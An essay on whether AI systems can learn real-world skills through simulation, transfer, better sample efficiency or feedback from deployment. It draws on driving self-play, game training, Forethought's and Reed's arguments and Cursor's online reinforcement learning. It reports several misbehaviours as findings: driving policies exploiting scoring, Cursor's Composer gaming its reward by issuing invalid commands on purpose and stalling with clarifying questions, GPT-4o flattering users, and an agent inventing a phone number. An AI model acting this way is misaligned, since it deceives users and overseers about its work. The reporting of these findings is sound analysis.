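Driving is a useful test because simulated driving can be compared with real driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a network that controlled every road user in simulated traffic. It practised for 20 billion steps, each a tenth of a simulated second. This amounted to about 63 years of driving and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then tested the network on 10,000 new scenes in which the other vehicles replayed the movements of real ones.

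| Training | Human driving data | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human reference | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Imitation of human drivers | 52 days | 1.6% |

The network trained by self-play alone had learned habits that suited its copies but not people, such as driving very fast and squeezing through narrow gaps. For the second version, the researchers trained another network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play network for driving differently from the imitator. This worked better than imitation with 2,500 times as much human data, which supports the idea that simulation can replace most real examples.

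The system is still far from a usable driver. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so at-fault collisions in 0.7% of scenes amount to about one every 20 minutes of driving. Some of these collisions might not happen on a real street, since the replayed vehicles can't react. In the 200 hardest scenes, the rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

The simulator also depended on more than 30 minutes of real experience, because its road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from Waymo's recorded drives. The network receives information only about nearby road users, road edges and lane markings, so it couldn't have learned to follow a police officer's hand signals, however long it trained. Waymo's failures in 2026 were largely of this kind.

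Better simulators can fill some of these gaps. *TerraZero* (2026) describes one that enforces traffic rules, generates rare dangerous situations and runs 1.3 million agent-steps per second. Policies trained in it without human demonstrations could drive in unfamiliar cities, and even on the left. But *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), from a project to put a self-play driver on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, reports policies that ignored stop signs, exploited the scoring at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. The last fault probably comes from practising with copies of oneself.

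Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 39.4% for the next best model listed. We can't tell from these simulated results how well it would control a real robot.

### From ten million examples to ten thousand

The most ambitious reply is that practice in easy domains will carry over to hard ones. Cotra and Narayanan discussed this as a strategy AI companies seem to be following. In Cotra's illustration, an AI might need 10 million real examples of long tasks to learn to be a lawyer, but only 10,000 if it had first done 10 million runs in various video games.

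In the earlier arithmetic for driving, where each round is ten times larger than the last, a thousandfold saving would reduce four further rounds to one, or six years to 18 months. But it wouldn't make any single example arrive sooner, so a legal case that takes a year would still take a year.

The numbers are Cotra's guess, and nobody seems to have measured the saving for a whole profession. Cornelisse and colleagues found an even larger saving, but their system was practising the same activity it was meant to perform, driving. Transfer between different activities looks much weaker. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small language models in one of five environments, including an online shop, a simulated household and a crafting game, and tested them in all five. A 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points out of 100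 in the environment where it had practised, but only 3 in the others. Practice in a simple grid world cut its score in the shop from 29 to 10.

Games that resemble social life do somewhat better. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model on games such as Werewolves, in which players talk, vote and try to work out who is secretly on the other team. The model first imitated winning players and then learned from its own wins and losses. Its win rate against a stronger model rose from 33% to 81% in the three games it practised, and from 39% to 54% in three similar games it had never played.

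But the second gain was fragile. With a third more training, the win rate in the practised games rose to 86% while the rate in the new ones fell to 45%. When the researchers repeated the original training, the rate in the new games ended at 38%, no better than before any training. The model's skill at hiding its role also didn't carry over to an opponent it hadn't trained against, apparently because it had learned to fool one particular model.

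Transfer from games to mathematics is better established. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that practice on arcade games such as Snake improved a model's answers to mathematics questions. In *Stratagem* (2026), self-play on several games raised scores on a competition mathematics test by 6.7 points more than self-play on a single game. Both papers used small models, and larger ones may transfer more. But mathematics questions have definite answers, just as games have winners, so these results don't yet show transfer to open-ended work.

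### Narayanan's tests in late 2026

Narayanan told Cotra in April 2025 that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against his thesis, as would a truly convincing simulation. The published experiments fall well short of such generalisation. Driving simulators still leave out much of what goes wrong on real roads, and there is little sign of a convincing simulated office.

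He also said the most persuasive experiment would be to take any real-world ability, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client, and develop it mostly in a laboratory. Research mathematics comes closest, but it lacks the clients and unclear goals that make his examples hard. Waymo's driving system doesn't qualify because it learned on public roads.

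Freelance work is a harder case for him. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

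The index grades only the finished work, so we can't tell from it how the model learned to do this. The gain may have come from practice environments, from examples that experts wrote, or from what Anthropic learned as customers used its earlier models. The first explanation would count heavily against Narayanan's view, and the last would support it. In any case, the score rose 39 points in 13 months, so any real-world feedback the model needed came quickly. Narayanan's distinction between errors with minor and serious consequences may explain some of this speed, since a client can reject a bad freelance project.

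His last test was a general personal assistant that he would want to use, one that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights. He said this would be a "big shift" because it would mean overcoming half a dozen barriers within a year or two. He would also have found a slow and expensive agent very convincing if it were reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding.

Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, ran an experiment close to this in 2026. They asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which involved forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review. It succeeded for about $1,000, most of which was spent checking the app's status. But it forgot where it had stored the right login details, so a person had to step in, and it made up a phone number for the review form. Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents' reliability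 has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but an assistant that invents contact details would not pass Narayanan's test.

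## Can AI learn from less experience, or gather it faster?

Even if AI needs real experience, getting enough of it may not take long. Future systems might learn far more from each hour of experience than current ones do. Companies might also gather experience much faster, because they can run millions of copies of a system at once.

### The learner driver

A teenager who practises now and then can learn to drive within months, and some drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project contrast this with the two decades that self-driving cars took. They argue that any natural speed limit on learning to drive must be very high. They think Narayanan and Kapoor simply assume that AI will never learn from as little data as people do. They see no reason to believe this, or to expect improvement to stop at the human level, so they treat data efficiency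 as a variable that can change over the course of a forecast.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, estimates how much more data AI needs than people do. Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager learning to drive, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of everyday physical experience. A person takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood, whereas the leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Patel doubts that evolution did most of our training in advance, as some people argue, because the human genome is only about three gigabytes, while a large model's learned values take up terabytes.

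Making models bigger would not close the gap. Under the scaling law that DeepMind researchers published with their Chinchilla model in 2022, a language model's prediction error is roughly

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β,

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. A larger model shrinks only the A term. When developers balance size and data well, the A and B terms are about equal, so removing the A term altogether would let the B term nearly double without raising the error. Since β is about 0.28, an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data, which is also Patel's figure. Humans are thousands of times more efficient, so matching them would take a different way of learning.

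EfficientZero, a system Patel describes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is a small precedent for learning from less experience. It would probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. For every step in the real game, it simulates dozens of games internally. Most workplaces, unlike Atari games, are too complex to simulate this way.

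The comparison with teenagers also leaves out the need to prove safety. An examiner can pass a new driver after a short test because we know roughly how people who pass such tests go on to drive, and because society accepts that young drivers crash more often than older ones. We don't know how a new AI driver that passed the test would go on to drive, so its developer would still have to prove its safety on the road.

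### Rounds saved by a better learner

The rounds formula can be used to roughly estimate how much sample efficiency would have to improve. In its base case, the first round covers 10,000 miles, the last covers 100 million, and each round takes 18 months. If the system needs only 1/k as much experience, it saves log(k)/log(g) rounds, before rounding.

| Experience needed | Further rounds if each is 10 times larger | Further rounds if each is 3 times larger |
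|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 (6 years) | 9 (13.5 years) |
| 10 times less | 3 (4.5 years) | 7 (10.5 years) |
| 100 times less | 2 (3 years) | 5 (7.5 years) |
| 1,000 times less | 1 (18 months) | 3 (4.5 years) |
| 10,000 times less | 0 | 0 |

A hundredfold improvement in sample efficiency would be extraordinary, but with tenfold growth it would only halve the wait, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A ten-thousandfold improvement would support their critics, because the first small round would contain everything the system had to learn. By Patel's estimate, an AI that learned to drive as efficiently as a teenager would fall in the last two rows. Moderate gains therefore wouldn't make a fast takeoff possible, but near-human sample efficiency might.

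It isn't clear that AI training has been getting better at learning from less experience. Patel thinks models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. Even Forethought is unsure how much sample efficiency has risen, though it expects the gap to close.

### Forethought's argument

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could catch up quickly. In its scenario, AI first becomes as good as human researchers at AI research. Automated researchers then improve AI software very quickly inside a data centre, and in the process find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Finally, companies use this algorithm to train AI to do thousands of real jobs, using data they can gather in months.

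One objection is that the automated researchers would develop the algorithm on digital tasks, and trained networks transfer poorly even between digital tasks. Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can transfer even when the networks it trains don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Engineers designed the transformer, the type of network behind language models, for text, and it also works for images and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savannah and can use it to learn string theory. The automated researchers could also test for transfer as they worked, for instance by checking whether a method developed on code and mathematics could be used to learn World of Warcraft or an obscure accounting program.

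The distinction is sound, so the poor transfer of today's trained models is weak evidence about future algorithms. But most of the examples show only that a method works in a new domain, not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero could move from chess to Go because Go also has exact rules and allows almost unlimited simulated practice. Transformers can control robots, but Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for complex, open-ended robot work. Humans are a better example because we learn efficiently in almost every domain, though that ability evolved over an enormous number of real lives.

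For the last stage, Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the person who does it. Forethought is less sure that companies would share their data, but it expects AI companies to offer them more than they could earn from the data themselves, or to train a model for one firm's exclusive use. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software explosion.

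Forethought also explains how such deals could fail. Suppose three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. An AI company could raise the industry's profits to $9 with data from all three, but only to $5 with data from two. A firm that held out while the others sold could capture $4, more than the $3 it would get from an equal split of the $9, so each firm has a reason to hold out.

Forethought concedes that data shortages could significantly delay the first stage. It also expects a slowdown once AI invents its own methods, because AI learned today's methods from a large body of human writing, and no such writing will exist about the new ones. It would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the software explosion, though this is a guess. Either way, a delay in the first stage would postpone takeoff rather than slow it.

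### Data that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an isolated data centre would never reach Forethought's last stage. He assumes that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and says AI companies lack the data their models would need for it. Greater sample efficiency can't help, he argues, because most of the data don't exist. He thinks simulation can't supply them either, so superintelligence in most fields outside coding will have to wait for deployment throughout the economy. He argues that an isolated AI would get better at its own tests without getting better at the tasks they stand for. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

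Learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Reed grants that there is plenty of text about most jobs, but says it consists of description and advice and doesn't record the steps someone took to do the work. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is an exception because the text programmers left behind is the work itself.

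Forethought's cameras would solve much of this problem for existing jobs. Data that nobody has recorded may still be easy to record, and Reed himself mentions that an AI company could hire workers and film them, though he thinks this would be slow and expensive. But a film of a saleswoman shows how customers responded to her offers, not how they would respond to the AI's. Reed's more fundamental point, which he credits to the economists Mises and Hayek, is that some information, such as who will buy a new product, doesn't exist until people make choices.

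Reed also asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought seems to have the stronger argument here, because the researchers would have some real tasks, and a sample far too small to train an AI lawyer might still be enough to show which of two training methods works better.

Patel is more concerned with time. He argues that AI has improved fastest where a computer can both check the result and run the task thousands of times from the same starting point. Nobody can do that with a court case or an election. The outcome may take months or years, and it's hard to tell which decision caused it when you can't rerun events with that decision changed. If a business takes three years to succeed or fail, and the second attempt depends on what the first one taught, the two attempts take six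 years, however efficient the learner. According to Transformer, even people who expect a fast takeoff mostly accept this. It gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

But humans face the same delays, and some still become good at business or law, partly by studying how other people's decisions turned out. An AI that learned as well as they do could study the same history. The delays therefore seem a better argument against AI far surpassing human experts than against AI matching them. This makes the argument less useful to Narayanan and Kapoor than it first appears, because strong AGI, as they and the *AI 2027* team jointly define it, only has to match top humans.

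### An intelligence explosion through deployment

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which deployment speeds up AI progress instead of limiting it. Copies of an AI take jobs throughout the economy, and each learns from its own work. The developer merges what they have learned into a shared model, which can then do more jobs and do them better. Patel also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about diffusion, because he thinks companies would adopt a truly human-like AI more easily than they hire people.

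Some products already have the necessary scale. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and the AI Futures Project asks how data-efficient ChatGPT would have to become to learn something useful from a few hundred million conversations a day. In the rounds formula, mass release raises E, the exposure in the first round. A chatbot that reaches 100 million people in its first week may need no further rounds, if its mistakes are harmless enough for the company to release it to that many people at once.

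A commenter on Patel's essay argued that AI could make up for poor sample efficiency by running many copies. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job that takes the person six months. It would need 500 years of experience, which 10,000 copies could gather in about 18 days. This works only where many similar jobs exist at once. The commenter made an exception for war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The approach also fails for knowledge specific to one company. Ten thousand copies in 10,000 firms could learn a great deal about accounting if the firms let them pool what they learned, but each copy would still have to learn how its own firm works.

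Patel himself expects diminishing returns from adding more AI workers. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. But a larger fleet still finds rare, dangerous failures sooner, such as Waymo's at closed lanes.

### Continual learning by late 2026

Patel's scenario depends on continual learning, which means updating a model while it is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that companies usually collect feedback, train a new version, test it and then release it instead. Between releases, the model learns nothing permanent from its users.

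One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training changes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and can overwrite older knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the workarounds in use at the start of 2026, such as keeping notes in a separate database, giving models a longer context (the text they can consider at once), and adding small sets of extra weights while leaving the main ones alone. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make such workarounds quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

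Models learn efficiently from their context and can often pick up a company's naming convention from one example. But context takes a lot of memory. By Patel's figures, Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for each token of context, so a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes. Weights store information far more compactly, but training them normally takes many more examples than one user provides.

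Self-distillation may get around this. After a long session, developers train the model to make the same predictions without the session in its context as it makes with it. What the model learned then stays in its weights after the context is gone. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), proponents claim this allows almost seamless continual learning without catastrophic forgetting.

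Broader comparisons are less encouraging. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight methods, including self-distillation, on a sequence of tasks. Methods that rewrite the model's instructions adapted quickly but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from rewards as they come in, learned changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. In November, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) was still comparing agents that keep their lessons in context, in weights or in both.

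Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. In December 2025, Patel forecast that companies would soon release partial versions but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The published work looks closer to Patel's forecast, though the companies may have better unpublished methods.

### Cursor's two-hour rounds

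A company can learn from live users without solving continual learning in general if they all use its product for much the same thing. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they retrain it on whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

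0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model scores best if it makes a suggestion only when the probability that the user will accept it is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor then tried a similar approach on Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

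This is the feedback loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, with rounds that last hours instead of months. It is good evidence that learning from deployment isn't always slow. But Cursor can move this fast because programmers react to suggestions almost immediately and lose little time on bad ones. The gains for Composer are also modest, and both models learn from all users together, not separately for each company.

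Composer also found ways to score well without being useful. At first the team threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. The engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards.

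Even honest acceptance is an imperfect target. GitHub first optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also measures how much of the accepted code programmers keep.

### When users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user approval in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a small trial before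 release, users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial results and released it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to withdraw it on Monday. Deployment therefore exposed within days a fault that the company's tests had missed, which is how the feedback loop should work. But OpenAI's staff, not the model, learned the right lesson. Training on the ratings had helped make the model flatter users, and ten times as many ratings would probably have made it better at flattery.

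In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to measure. Someone can rate an answer in a second, but may need a year to find out whether advice about changing jobs was good, and probably won't come back to tell ChatGPT. Even if they do, it's hard to know how much the advice affected the result. A billion users therefore provide very little information about how things turned out for them, although they provide an enormous amount about what they like. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that some of what users write can't support any lasting change to the model.

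Patel's sketch of continual learning at the end of 2027 has a similar weakness. In it, a person works with an AI for a week and then gives it a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the AI learned. A rating after a week's work is far more informative than one after a single answer. Jackson and colleagues likewise expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because the user judges a finished result. A week may be long enough to see whether a piece of software works, but a thumbs up for a legal strategy would still be only the client's opinion.
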